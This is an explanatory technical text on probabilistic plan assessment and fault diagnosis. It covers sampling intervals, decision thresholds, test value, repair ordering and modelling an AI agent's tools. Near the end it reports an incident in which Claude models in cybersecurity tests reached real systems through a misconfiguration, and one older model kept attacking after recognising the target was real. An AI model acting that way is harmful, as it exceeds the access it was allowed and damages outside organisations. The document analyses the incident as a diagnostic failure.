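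SampleSearch was fastest in scenarios 1 and 2, and likelihood weighting in scenario 3. Scenarios 2 and 3 have networks of the same size, so size alone does not determine the time. Maier and colleagues suggest running several methods at once and using the narrowest interval. All the methods are slow when the interval must be very narrow. In scenario 1, even SampleSearch took 80 seconds to narrow the interval to a width of 0.0025, longer than the exact calculation took.

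### Checking the interval

Maier and colleagues call their interval a Clopper–Pearson interval, but their formula gives a slightly different one. Both use the beta distribution, a family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. For *a* successes and *b* failures, the standard Clopper–Pearson interval at 95 per cent is

lower limit = 2.5 per cent point of Beta(a, b + 1)

upper limit = 97.5 per cent point of Beta(a + 1, b)

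The 2010 formula takes both limits from Beta(a + 1, b + 1), which gives a Bayesian interval. It assumes that every success probability is equally likely before sampling, as the researchers state in their explanation. The printed results fit the Bayesian formula. They give an upper limit of 0.029 for a maze with no successes in 100 samples. If all 5 per cent of the allowed error goes on one side, the Bayesian formula gives 0.0292 and the Clopper–Pearson formula gives 0.0295, which rounds to 0.030.

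The difference between the standard (Clopper–Pearson) interval and the Bayesian one hardly matters in practice. With 60 successes in 100 samples, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.497 to 0.697 and the Bayesian interval is 0.502 to 0.691. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider because it must contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that value is.

Unequal weights are a more serious problem, because a binomial interval counts every sample equally. Likelihood weighting avoids the problem in this model. The stations and mazes completely determine the alarms, so samples that don't match the alarms have zero weight and all the others have the same weight. The other two methods can favour some trajectories over others, and the program then has to correct for this with unequal weights.

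The published sample counts suggest that something went wrong here. The number of samples that a binomial interval needs depends on the success probability p and the desired width:

n ≈ 15.4 × p(1 − p) / width²

For p = 0.604 and a width of 0.0025, this gives about 588,000 samples. Likelihood weighting took 588,020 and backward simulation 588,860. SampleSearch, which looked fastest, took 614,700, the number the formula gives for p = 0.5. It may therefore have been converging on the wrong answer, since an interval that narrow around 0.5 would be far from the exact value of 0.604. This is only an inference from the counts, because Maier and colleagues print no intervals for SampleSearch in scenario 1, but one would expect an estimate near 0.5 if the program had counted its samples without weighting them properly.

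When weights are unequal, a common measure of how much information the samples contain is the *effective sample size*. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) defines it as the number of direct samples that would give the same precision. A standard approximation is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 99 samples have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, so a binomial interval based on 100 samples would be far too narrow.

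Replacing n with the effective sample size helps but is not always safe. *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling* (2010) describes a statistical test with 20 million weighted samples and an effective sample size of about 988. That would normally be plenty, yet the test would still report significant results much too often. The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights drawn so far, so it cannot account for a rare, very heavy sample not yet drawn.

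### When no sample fails

Suppose that a plan succeeds in every one of n independent samples. Its failure probability p may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and p is only implausible at the 95 per cent level if this chance is below 0.05. The upper limit is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand clean samples allow a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, and it takes about 3 million to bring the limit down to one in a million. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

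*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of samples needed by making the dangerous fault more common and correcting for this with weights, as with the rare faults in a particle filter. Suppose that a plan's only risk is a fault with a probability of 0.0001. Plain sampling produces one failure in 10,000 samples on average, and often none. If the program raises the fault's probability to 0.1, about 1,000 of the 10,000 samples fail, and each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate will usually be within 6 per cent of the true value, a precision that would take about 11 million plain samples. If the readings also restrict which trajectories count, the program can divide by the total weight instead of the unknown probability of the readings. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) describes this self-normalised version. Somebody must know which faults to make more common. If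 a plan fails through a combination of faults that nobody thought of, the program may draw that combination even less often than plain sampling would.

### Adding up every trajectory

An exact method accounts for every trajectory without listing each one. In scenario 1, Maier and colleagues used *variable elimination*, which removes the network's variables one at a time by summing over their values. Each removal creates a table that links the removed variable's neighbours, and the method runs out of memory when a table includes too many neighbours.

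In 2010 an engineer had to write the template as a Bayesian logic network. *Compiling AI Engineering Models for Probabilistic Inference* introduced an automatic translation from PHCAs to relational models, which are templates of this general kind. The engineer can then keep drawing boxes and arrows while a program produces the Bayesian network for a given problem, although the calculation is no easier. For the cutter, "blunt" would become a statement that is true or false at each time step, and the arrow from "blunt" to "broken" would become an entry in a probability table. The researchers tested this approach on plan assessment and found it a promising alternative to listing the most probable trajectories.

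*Weighted model counting*, an exact method, turns the network into a logical formula and attaches the probabilities to it as weights. Each way of making the formula true is one complete trajectory, and its weight is the product of its probabilities. As before, the program divides the weight of the successful trajectories by the total weight, but it includes every trajectory.

The program saves work by calculating shared parts only once. For the cutter, the total weight of the successes is

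0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.18 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.196

The first term covers a cutter that was blunt during assembly, and the second covers one that was sharp. Dividing by 0.28 gives 0.70 again. *Compilation* stores such a nested sum as a diagram or circuit before the machine starts. When new readings arrive, the program sets the terms that contradict them to zero and recomputes the sum, which takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

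Dal, Hommersom and colleagues, in *Model-based Probabilistic Diagnosis in Large Cyberphysical Systems* (2024), used this method to find leaks in artificial pipe networks, because companies would not let them publish real industrial models. They varied the number of parallel pipes and the number of layers that the fluid flows through:

| Parallel pipes | Layers | Variables | Compilation | Calculation afterwards |
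|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 223 | 0.10 s | 0.004 s |
| 5 | 200 | 4,023 | 0.24 s | 0.020 s |
| 7 | 200 | 5,631 | 6.3 s | 0.043 s |
| 8 | 10 | 355 | 38.8 s | 0.037 s |

The network with 355 variables took about 160 times as long to compile as the one with 4,023. All the pipes meet in a joint, and its probability table needs an entry for every combination of incoming flows and faults, so each extra pipe makes the model about six times as large, while extra layers add very little. A factory schedule is also long but narrow, since it repeats the same few stations over many time steps. The comparison is loose, because the pipes affect each other only where they split and join, while factory stations affect each other throughout the schedule through the products.

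Compilation takes far more computation than any other step. In *Reducing the cost of probabilistic knowledge compilation* (2017), Dal, Michels and Lucas proposed dividing a network into parts and compiling each separately. This helps most when few variables connect the parts.

### Working backwards from the goal

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability that a system satisfies a condition written in temporal logic. Maier and colleagues suggest that plan success could be such a condition, for example "at the end of the plan, the product is flawless with a probability above 0.9". A model checker can work backwards from the end of the plan. Let S(m) be the probability that a sharp cutter survives m further cuts, and B(m) the same for a blunt one. Both equal 1 when m = 0, and otherwise

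S(m) = 0.9 × S(m − 1) + 0.1 × B(m − 1)

B(m) = 0.5 × B(m − 1)

For two cuts, this gives the same 0.95 and 0.25 as the earlier hand calculation. The program can calculate these values overnight, before any alarm, because they do not depend on the sensor readings. Maier and colleagues knew of no model checker that took such readings into account while a plant was running. For a fixed plan, however, diagnosis can supply the posterior probability that the cutter is blunt, and weighting the two values by this probability gives 0.70 again.

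This division of labour works well as long as a program can store a value for each state of the system and keep an exact belief state. Adding time steps only repeats the calculation, but each additional component multiplies the number of states. For the spacecraft with 10¹⁸ states, neither task is feasible without a more compact representation.

### Choosing a method

When one behaviour is much more probable than the others, listing the most probable trajectories is a good way to find out what happened, because the first trajectory includes the fault. The method is less good for measuring risk. For the earlier 100-step plan, whose true risk of failure is 9.5 per cent, a list of 11 trajectories gave an estimate of 1.1 per cent. A thousand random samples would contain about 95 failures and give an interval of roughly 7.8 to 11.5 per cent.

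Sampling helps most when the probability is spread over many trajectories that are each unlikely. In the earlier counterexample, the ten most likely trajectories gave an estimate of 0 instead of 0.8. A hundred random samples would contain about 80 successes, which gives a confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.87. Irrelevant detail in the model does not distort the estimate either, because splitting a trajectory into ten variants leaves their combined probability unchanged.

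For rare disasters, an exact method is best if the model is small enough. Otherwise, a search for the most probable failure may be more useful than plain sampling or a list of the most probable trajectories. Maier and colleagues mention earlier work on verifying control programs that searches for failures in this way. Before any readings arrive, the probability of a single failing trajectory is a lower limit on the plan's risk of failure. Finding one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is enough to reject a plan that must fail no more than once in a million runs, whereas a thousand clean samples would have given no reason to doubt it.

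### Errors in the model

None of these intervals measures whether the model is right. If we assume that a sharp cutter has a 0.1 chance of going blunt at each cut, 10,000 usable samples would give an interval of about 0.69 to 0.71 for the plan's success probability. If the real chance is 0.05, the success probability is 0.82, and if it is 0.2, the success probability is 0.54. Getting this one number wrong by a factor of two therefore causes a much larger error than sampling does, and drawing more samples only narrows the interval around the wrong value. An exact calculation that used the wrong chance would also give the wrong success probability.

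An engineer who knows only that the chance lies between 0.05 and 0.2 could report the plan's probability of success as a range from 0.54 to 0.82. *Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling* (2018) develops sampling methods for estimating the lower end of such a range, which is the lowest expected value over a set of possible models. A cautious operator could compare that value with the required success rate.

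The range covers only the models in the set. When a drug trial records no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a plan that never fails in simulation. If the cutter can also work loose from its holder and no model includes this, no trajectory will contain it, and the plan's real chance of success may be well below the whole range.

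## Choosing to continue, stop, replan or test

To decide whether to finish a plan with a success probability of 0.70, an operator also needs a decision rule. In 2010 Maier and colleagues proposed a procedure that compares the probability with two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, the program continues the plan. Below the lower one, it stops the plan and requests a new one. Between the two, it gathers more information and assesses the plan again. The procedure takes the thresholds as given, but an operator can derive them from what a good product, a flawed product and an abandoned plan are worth.

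### Thresholds from gains and losses

Let G be the gain from a good product, L the loss from a flawed one, S the value of stopping, and p the plan success probability. Continuing has an expected value of p × G − (1 − p) × L. This is more than S when

p > (L + S) / (G + L)

Suppose that a good robot arm is worth 1, a flawed one is worth −2 because it wastes parts and machine time, and stopping is worth 0. Continuing is then better than stopping if the probability of success is above 2/3. When the cutter has two further cuts to make, the plan succeeds with probability 0.70, so continuing is slightly better, with an expected value of 0.10.

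The value of stopping can reverse this decision. If stopping frees the machine for other work worth 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.73 and the operator should stop. If stopping would leave a half-finished bracket blocking the station, a loss of 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.50.

When the program estimates p by sampling, the interval around the estimate may include the threshold. For Maze 1 in the earlier example, the interval from 100 samples includes the threshold of 2/3, but the interval from 10,000 samples is clearly below it. The operator needed more samples, and opening the machine to settle the question would have been a waste.

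### What a test is worth

Now suppose that the operator can inspect the cutter, which is blunt with probability 0.357. If it is blunt, the plan succeeds with probability 0.25 and continuing is worth −1.25, so the operator stops and gets 0. If it is sharp, the plan succeeds with probability 0.95 and continuing is worth 0.85. With a free and perfect inspection, the expected value is

0.643 × 0.85 + 0.357 × 0 = 0.546

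Continuing without an inspection is worth 0.10. An inspection that never misjudges a cutter adds 0.446, which is the most the operator should give up for it. If the inspector misjudges 10% of blunt cutters and 10% of sharp ones, the inspection adds 0.347. Even a perfect forecast of whether the arm will be flawed would add only 0.60, because the operator would gain 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.70.

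A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. For example, if the penalty for a flawed arm were only 0.3, the threshold would be 0.23, and the operator would continue even with a blunt cutter.

The test's value also depends on the alternatives to the current plan. Suppose the operator can fit a new cutter for 0.3. Replacing the cutter without inspecting it is worth 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55, slightly more than inspecting it and stopping if it is blunt. Inspecting it first and replacing it only if it is blunt is worth 0.743. The inspection is then worth 0.193, the expected saving from avoiding needless replacements.

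The cost of a test determines how far apart the two thresholds are. Let b be the probability that the cutter is blunt and c the cost of the inspection. With two further cuts and no spare cutter, continuing is worth 0.85 − 2.10b and inspecting is worth 0.85(1 − b) − c. Inspecting is better than continuing when b is above c/1.25, and better than stopping when b is below 1 − c/0.85. Since the plan success probability is 0.95 − 0.70b, these limits give the following thresholds:

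| Cost of the inspection | Continue above | Stop below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 or more | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The middle range is wide when the test has a low cost and disappears when the cost is 0.51 or more. Each pair of thresholds applies only to this inspection and this plan. A program that can calculate the expected value of every option does not need thresholds.

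### Choosing the next measurement

Calculating a test's value requires the plan, the gains and the losses. Diagnostic programs often use a simpler criterion, which is how much a measurement should reduce the uncertainty about the faults. They measure this uncertainty by its *entropy*:

H = −Σ Pr(diagnosis) × log₂ Pr(diagnosis)

The entropy of the diagnosis is 0 bits when one diagnosis is certain and 1 bit when there are two equally probable diagnoses. De Kleer and Williams used this entropy in the General Diagnostic Engine to choose where to measure next. Kuhn calculates the expected reduction equivalently as the entropy of the measurement's result minus the entropy the result would still have if the diagnosis were known. When each diagnosis predicts exactly one result, the second term is zero, so the best measurement is the one whose result has the highest entropy.

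For the multiplier circuit, the four minimal diagnoses have an entropy of 1.08 bits. The probability that M1 is broken is 0.495. Its output should be 4 if it is broken and 6 otherwise. Measuring the output of M1 reduces the entropy by 1.00 bit on average, compared with 0.08 bits for M2 and 0.05 bits for M3.

The most informative measurement may be a poor choice for a particular plan. Suppose that a plan uses only M3, that success is worth 1, and that a wrong result is worth −500. M3 is broken with probability 0.005, so continuing is worth −1.5 and the operator should stop. If the operator measures M1 and finds it broken, which happens in slightly under half of all cases, M3 must be working and the plan can continue. Otherwise the probability that M3 is broken rises to 0.01 and the plan has to stop, so measuring M1 is worth 0.495. Measuring M3 provides less than a twentieth as much information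 about the faults but is worth 0.995, about twice as much, because it nearly always allows the plan to continue. In the factory, inspecting the cutter removes 0.94 bits of uncertainty but adds no value to the plan for the maze, which has already left the machining station.

Reducing entropy makes more sense when the purpose is to repair the machine, or when nobody knows which plans will come next.

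### Production plans that also reveal faults

Kuhn's dissertation develops *pervasive diagnosis*, in which a machine continues production using plans chosen to help locate a fault as well. He compares it with passive diagnosis, which observes normal production without influencing it, and explicit diagnosis, which stops production to run plans chosen only for the information they provide.

The example is a modular printer at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) that can send each sheet along many routes through its paper-handling modules and print engines. Kuhn treats each action of a module, such as moving paper in one direction, as a component that can fail separately.

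The method works only under three conditions. The machine must carry out a series of plans, so that information from one can improve the next. It must be able to reach the same goal in several ways, or at least at different settings, such as speeds. The observation must leave the product usable, which excludes tests that cut it open.

After a sheet comes out damaged, the diagnostic program updates the probability that each action is faulty. The planner then considers the routes that would print the next sheet as requested. If there is only one fault, the probability that a route includes the faulty action is the sum of its actions' fault probabilities. The planner chooses the route for which this sum is closest to a target, the printer prints the sheet, and the program uses the result to update the probabilities again.

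For a persistent fault, which spoils every sheet, the target probability of failure is 0.5. Suppose that a sheet fails on a route with three actions, each equally likely to be at fault. Sending the next sheet along the same route would provide no information, because it would certainly fail again. A route that shares only the first action has a one-in-three chance of failing. If it fails, the first action is at fault. If it succeeds, the fault lies in one of the other two actions, each with a probability of one half.

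An intermittent fault spoils only some sheets, so a success is weaker evidence that the actions on a route work. Most of the information comes from failures, and a failure narrows the search more if the route contains fewer suspects. The target is therefore lower, at about 0.37 for an action that spoils one sheet in ten. It approaches 1/e, also about 0.37, as the fault spoils fewer sheets.

Checking every route would take too long, so Kuhn's planner works backwards from the output tray. For each point in the machine, it calculates the least and the most suspicion that the rest of a route could add. It can then discard partial routes that are bound to end further from the target than another route. An adjustable setting determines how much weight information gets relative to speed.

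Kuhn tested the method on a simulated printer with four print engines and 48 possible actions, making each action faulty in turn. The normal rate was 3.1 sheets per second, and pervasive diagnosis reduced it to 1.9. After diagnosis, a technician replaced modules from most to least suspect until the printer worked. Each replacement took 150 seconds, enough time to print 465 sheets. The table shows the expected number of sheets lost when repair began at the best moment for each method, with the average number of modules replaced in brackets:

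| Chance that the faulty action spoils a sheet | Passive | Explicit | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,012 (2.01) | 515 (1) | 510 (1) |
| 0.1 | 1,055 (2.10) | 591 (1) | 548 (1) |
| 0.01 | 1,010 (2.01) | 947 (1.41) | 769 (1.01) |

Pervasive diagnosis lost the fewest sheets in every case. For persistent faults it was only about 1 per cent better than explicit diagnosis, since a few test sheets were enough to find the fault. For the rarest faults it was 19 per cent better, because production could continue during the roughly 200 seconds needed to find them.

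The passive baseline made no adjustment after detecting the fault, so the experiments do not show whether pervasive diagnosis would beat sending sheets around the suspect modules and postponing the repair. In Kuhn's simplified cost model, explicit diagnosis became cheaper than pervasive diagnosis when he doubled the uncertainty that production plans left. This suggests that the advantage of pervasive diagnosis depends on how well production plans can isolate a fault.

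Wasted paper costs little, so a printer can try routes that are quite likely to fail. With the robot arm's gains and losses, a plan with a success probability of 0.5 has an expected value of −0.5. Choosing that plan to gain information would make sense only if the result raised the expected value of later decisions by more than 0.5.

### Estimating fault probabilities from counts

A printer that runs continuously produces too many results to store in full. For each action, Kuhn's program stores only the number of successful plans that used it (s) and the number of failed plans that used it (f). Palo Alto Research Center's patent on the same method, *Methods and systems for continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities*, adds two counts for the plans that did not use the component.

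If there is exactly one fault and it is persistent, a successful plan clears every action it used, and a failed plan clears every action it did not use. If the fault is intermittent, only the second rule holds. The program then gives each remaining suspect a weight:

w = [s / (s + f)]^s × [f / (s + f)]^f

The fraction f/(s + f) estimates how often the action would make a plan fail if it were the faulty one. The weight w is the probability of the action's record under that estimate. Multiplying each weight by the action's prior and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posteriors.

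In Kuhn's example, a printer has six actions, A to F, and one in every 1,001 plans that use D fails because of it. The printer repeats four plans that use different combinations of the actions. After 2,000 successes, a plan that uses B, C, D and E fails, which rules out A and F. C and D have each been used in 1,000 successful plans, and B and E in 1,500. The posterior probability of being faulty is 0.3 each for C and D and 0.2 each for B and E, which are less likely to be at fault because they were used in more successful plans. After another 2,000 successes, a plan that uses D, E and F fails. This rules out B and C, and the probabilities become 0.7 for D and 0.3 for E. After eight failures, the probability for D is 0.96.

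These are the probabilities that an action has the fault, and the probability that a plan fails is much smaller. Even if D is certainly the faulty action, a plan that uses it once fails only about once in 1,001 runs, so an operator may reasonably keep using a component that is almost certainly faulty.

We can tell two actions apart from the counts only if some plans use one without the other, which is another reason to vary the routes. The rule that a failure clears every action the plan didn't use also holds only if there is a single fault. If B and D are both faulty, a failure caused by B in a plan without D wrongly clears D. The program for multiple faults therefore assigns probabilities to whole diagnoses.

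A long record of success can also hide a new fault, because it takes many failures to outweigh the earlier successes. Kuhn recommends multiplying the counts by a number such as 0.99999 at every update, so that a result from 100,000 updates ago has about 37 per cent of the weight of a new one.

### Putting repairs and observations in order

Once the operator has stopped a plan, the next decision is what to repair first. Srinivas and Horvitz (2013), in *Exploiting System Hierarchy to Compute Repair Plans in Probabilistic Model-Based Diagnosis*, a paper first presented in 1995, consider a technician who replaces one component at a time and checks the output after each replacement. If the replacements cost c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, the expected cost of a sequence is

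c₁ + Pr(still wrong after 1) × (c₂ + Pr(still wrong after 2) × (c₃ + …))

Pill and de Kleer, in *Assessing Diagnosis Algorithms*, give an example in which one of three components is broken, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each replacement costs 1. Replacing the components in order from most to least likely to be broken has an expected cost of 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. The opposite order has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5.

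With a single fault, the cheapest order is to replace components in descending order of their probability of being broken divided by their replacement cost. When costs differ, the most probable fault therefore does not always come first. If the first component costs 5 to replace and the other two still cost 1, starting with the first gives an expected cost of 5.5. Starting with the component whose probability is 0.3, and then replacing the expensive one, gives an expected cost of 4.6.

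That shortcut does not apply when several components may be broken. Srinivas and Horvitz allow for this, but their exact method has to compare every possible order of the components, and ten components can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. They reduce the work by grouping components into subsystems. A technician can pay to inspect a subsystem's inputs and output. If the output is wrong, the technician either replaces the whole subsystem or repairs its parts one by one, depending on the subsystem's price and the expected cost of repairing the parts.

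Their definition of a successful repair is narrow. The technician stops as soon as the output is right for the input that revealed the problem, although another broken component might still produce errors with different inputs. Warnquist (2011), in *Computer-Assisted Troubleshooting for Efficient Off-board Diagnosis*, sets a stricter goal for truck repairs, requiring the model to assign probability 1 to the whole system being free of faults. A sensible goal for a plan lies between the two. The components that the plan will use must work for the inputs they will receive, but other faults need not be repaired first.

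Warnquist's program recommends observations and repairs chosen to minimise the expected total cost of fixing a truck. For example, if a cab's climate control produces the wrong temperature, the electronic control unit or a temperature sensor may be at fault. A mechanic may replace the control unit because that is quicker, but trying the cheaper sensor first could cost less overall.

Time spent calculating also adds to the cost, because the mechanic and the truck are waiting. Warnquist's search algorithm therefore keeps a bound on how far its current recommendation may be from the best one, and can stop when further calculation is no longer worthwhile. In a case study of a truck's hydraulic braking system, the algorithm found plans with lower expected costs in less time than earlier algorithms.

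### Tests that change the system

All the calculations so far assume that a test reveals the system's condition without altering it. Kuhn states this assumption, and also assumes that a sheet of paper cannot damage the printer. He notes that on a production line carrying heavy objects, however, an object sent the wrong way could damage the machine.

A trial cut on scrap metal tests the cutter but also wears it. Suppose the trial reveals the cutter's condition perfectly and the metal is free. A sharp cutter has a 0.1 chance of going blunt during the trial, and a blunt one has a 0.5 chance of breaking. The probability that the cutter is sharp afterwards is 0.643 × 0.9 = 0.579, so the expected value is 0.579 × 0.85 = 0.492, compared with 0.546 for a harmless inspection. The trial cut is still worth 0.39, but it also has an 18 per cent chance of breaking the cutter. If a broken cutter costs the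 factory more than about 2.2, the trial does more harm than good.

Repairs can go wrong in a similar way. Pill and de Kleer give the example of a new fuse that blows immediately because another fault remains in the circuit. A technician who assumes that a repaired part stays repaired will continue with the wrong diagnosis.

A program can account for these effects by giving each test or repair its own transition probabilities, as it does for any other command. If the model leaves out the possible damage, the program will overestimate the value of testing. Software tests can have such effects too. For example, a test payment may move real money.

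## Modelling an AI agent's tools and sensors

An AI agent that works through software usually consists of a language model, which chooses the actions, and a set of tools that carry them out. Suppose a customer has moved and such an agent has to correct the delivery address on an order. It plans to read the new address from a customer database and write it into the order system. We can assess this plan the way we assess the factory's schedule if we can describe the tools as components, list their health modes and assign a probability to each mode.

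### From machines to tools

In the factory, the cutter and the vibration sensor were separate parts, but an agent uses its tools both to act and to sense, because it observes the outside world only through what they return. A tool that may have failed is therefore often the only source of evidence about its own condition. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The hidden state includes "the runtime health of every service", and the agent sees only the conversation, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs. According to *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), the agent cannot tell directly whether a returned value is stale, whether an error will soon pass, or whether two conflicting answers come from a corrupted source.

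Faults that produce an error message, such as a timeout, are the easiest to notice. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) calls these signalled failures. In an unsignalled failure, the tool reports no error but returns content that is empty, cut short, corrupted or in the wrong format. A careful program can detect some of these. The example in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a cache that returns an out-of-date value of the correct type, is harder to detect.

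Tools that write data can also fail silently. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a tool's response may be missing, delayed or inconsistent with the system's state. Common agent designs nevertheless treat the response as accurate. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay twice.

An agent also depends on things that an engineer might not think of as parts:

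| Component | Ways it can fail | What the agent may see |
|---|---|---|
| Reading tool | Unavailable, stale, wrong format | An error, or an old value that looks current |
| Writing tool | Unavailable, silently failing | An error, or a report of success although nothing changed |
| Permission | Expired, too narrow, too broad | A refusal, or no sign at all if it is too broad |
| Memory | Outdated or wrong record | A note that looks like any other |
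| Isolation of the environment | Open to outside systems | Real systems that look like simulated ones |

*StateWise* (2026) treats the records in an agent's memory as components that may be faulty. Before the agent acts, a program tests which records would change the chosen action if they were different. It then looks for evidence about those records from the source that has authority over each one, corrects them and makes a new plan. An independent check covers the revised action and the agent's permissions. Like plan assessment, this method ignores faults that cannot affect the plan.

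A plan is a sequence of calls, each with a tool and the values passed to it. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026) defines the goal as a test on the state of the environment before and after the calls, and also requires the calls to be valid. In the address example, the test is whether the order contains the customer's current address. A reply of "address updated" does not show that it does, because a tool that silently fails to write the address sends the same reply.

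The agent also has to decide when to run a diagnosis. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) proposes doing so when the agent can no longer proceed on its usual assumptions without rechecking them. This covers stale evidence, repeated actions without progress, and doubt about a tool's side effects, as well as explicit errors.

### A stale reader and a silent writer

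The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculation does not come from a published study. The prior probability is 0.05 that the reading tool is stale and 0.02 that the writing tool fails silently. These faults are independent. Because the customer has just moved, the plan succeeds only if the reading tool is up to date and the writing tool works, so its probability of success is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931.

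Before starting, the agent reads a record whose correct value it already knows, such as an entry that an administrator changes every hour and publishes elsewhere. The value comes back wrong. This happens with probability 0.9 if the reader is stale and 0.01 if it is not, so Bayes' rule gives

Pr(stale | wrong value) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.045 / 0.0545 ≈ 0.826

The plan now succeeds with probability (1 − 0.826) × 0.98 ≈ 0.171. If the agent has a second, untested reader with the same prior, a plan that uses it instead still succeeds with probability 0.931. The agent does not need to be certain that the first reader is stale before switching. If that reader is up to date, switching lowers the chance of success only from 0.98 to 0.931, whereas keeping a stale reader makes the plan fail.

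The plan that uses the second reader succeeds with probability 0.931 only if that reader fails independently of the first. Suppose instead that both readers often draw on the same cache, so that when one is stale, the other is stale half the time. The wrong test value then raises the probability that the second reader is stale to 0.42, and the plan's probability of success falls to 0.57. Two tools with different names may well share a data supplier, and the agent may be unable to find out.

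An agent without a published value to check against might write a test record itself and read it back. A wrong result is then a conflict between the reader and the writer, because either could have caused it. Suppose the result is wrong with probability 0.9 when at least one of them has failed and 0.01 when both work. After a wrong result, the reader is stale with probability 0.63 and the writer is faulty with probability 0.25. Changing readers then gives the plan only a 0.71 probability of success, because the wrong result also makes a faulty writer more likely.

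A stale reader also does less harm when the data seldom change. If a customer's address has only a 0.1 chance of having changed since the last refresh, the original plan would still succeed about 90 per cent of the time after the bad test, even if the reader is probably faulty.

### When the isolation has failed

The last row of the table describes a real case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) concerns tests of how well the company's Claude models could break into simulated computer networks. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that ran the environment knew. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, a model reached real systems, and the models gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

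In this model, the isolation was a component that had failed. The plan to attack whatever was reachable was acceptable only while that component worked. Everyone involved treated the isolation as a fixed fact instead of a component with a health mode, which amounts to giving its failure a prior of zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior of zero. With a prior of 0.01, one observation 100 times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation would have raised the probability of failure to about one half.

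Such observations are hard to find because realistic simulations are designed to look real. One model considered that it might be on the real internet, but then found reasons to conclude that everything was staged. Checking the isolation from outside would have been more reliable. Anthropic lists carefully validating every internet path before the tests as one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

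Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is the company's judgement of its own products, and it fits some runs better than others. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but an older model recognised this and continued, which the failed isolation only partly explains. A diagnostic model of the whole system would also need a component for the language model.

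### Where the system model could come from

An agent's developer often cannot see inside the tools, but can draw on several sources for a model of them.

Most tools come with a specification that lists their operations, inputs and output formats. It can describe normal behaviour without a fault model, so any return that violates it reveals a conflict. This catches wrong formats but not stale addresses, which have the right format. A specification also gives no failure probabilities. If the provider changes the tool without updating the specification, a diagnostic program will diagnose a working component as faulty. An explicit finite-state machine controls some agents, as in *DART* (2026), and provides another part of the model. It defines which steps the agent may take, but not how the tools used in those steps fail.

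Call logs can supply the missing probabilities. *Bench2Robust* (2026) uses logged runs of a retail agent to estimate, for each tool and type of error, how often the task still succeeds after that error. It represents each estimate as a beta distribution and gives the agent a summary. Some estimates for switching from one tool to another rest on only 6 to 20 cases. If all success rates were considered equally likely beforehand, four successes in six cases would give a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.90. The cases are also not a random sample. If an agent switches tools mainly on hard tasks, switching will look less effective than it is.

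Silent faults cause a larger error, because the log records them as successes. If a writer fails silently in 2 per cent of calls and the log marks all 1,000 calls as successful, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent. To correct this estimate, someone has to compare the log with the order system's records. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) likewise argues that a diagnosis should rest on authoritative records instead of outcomes or labels.

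A developer who can experiment with a tool can learn a model of it. In their 2021 paper *Automata Learning Enabling Model-Based Diagnosis*, Muškardin, Pill and colleagues send sequences of inputs to a running system, record the outputs and build the smallest automaton that fits them. They then test the automaton against the system and repeat the process if the two disagree. They include faults in the model by adding special inputs that trigger them.

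The main example is a coffee machine that charges two coins. One fault disables the button, and another makes the machine count one coin as two. The automaton for the working machine has 4 states, and the one that allows a single permanent fault has 12. If a customer inserts two coins, presses the button and gets nothing, the program runs the same inputs through the larger automaton and tries a fault at each point. It finds that the button must have failed before the customer pressed it.

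An agent's developer could do the same with a test copy of the customer database and a switch that makes it stale. The learned model would lack any behaviour that the tests never triggered. The method also needs a small set of inputs, so the developer would have to sort all queries into a few classes and might put queries that behave differently in the same class. The number of states in the model grows exponentially with the number of simultaneous faults. The model of a simulated crossroads with faulty traffic sensors already needed 3,807 states. Muškardin and colleagues' models of two network protocols with random faults, which are closer to an agent's tools, had only 17 and 12 states. Developers usually cannot inject faults into another company's live service. Learning from the service's logs would avoid this problem, but the researchers left that for later work.

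Developers can also write the model by hand in an *action language*, a formal notation for actions and their effects. *A Probabilistic Extension of Action Language BC+* (Lee and Wang, 2018) adds abnormal events with probabilities. In its example, a robot picks up a book, goes to the next room and puts the book down, but the book is not there. Picking up fails with probability 0.3, the robot drops a book it is holding with probability 0.2, and entering a room fails with probability 0.1. The most probable explanation is that the robot never picked up the book. If it saw the book in its hand, the most probable explanation is that it dropped the book. If it also finds that it is not in the second room, the most probable explanation is that it failed to enter.

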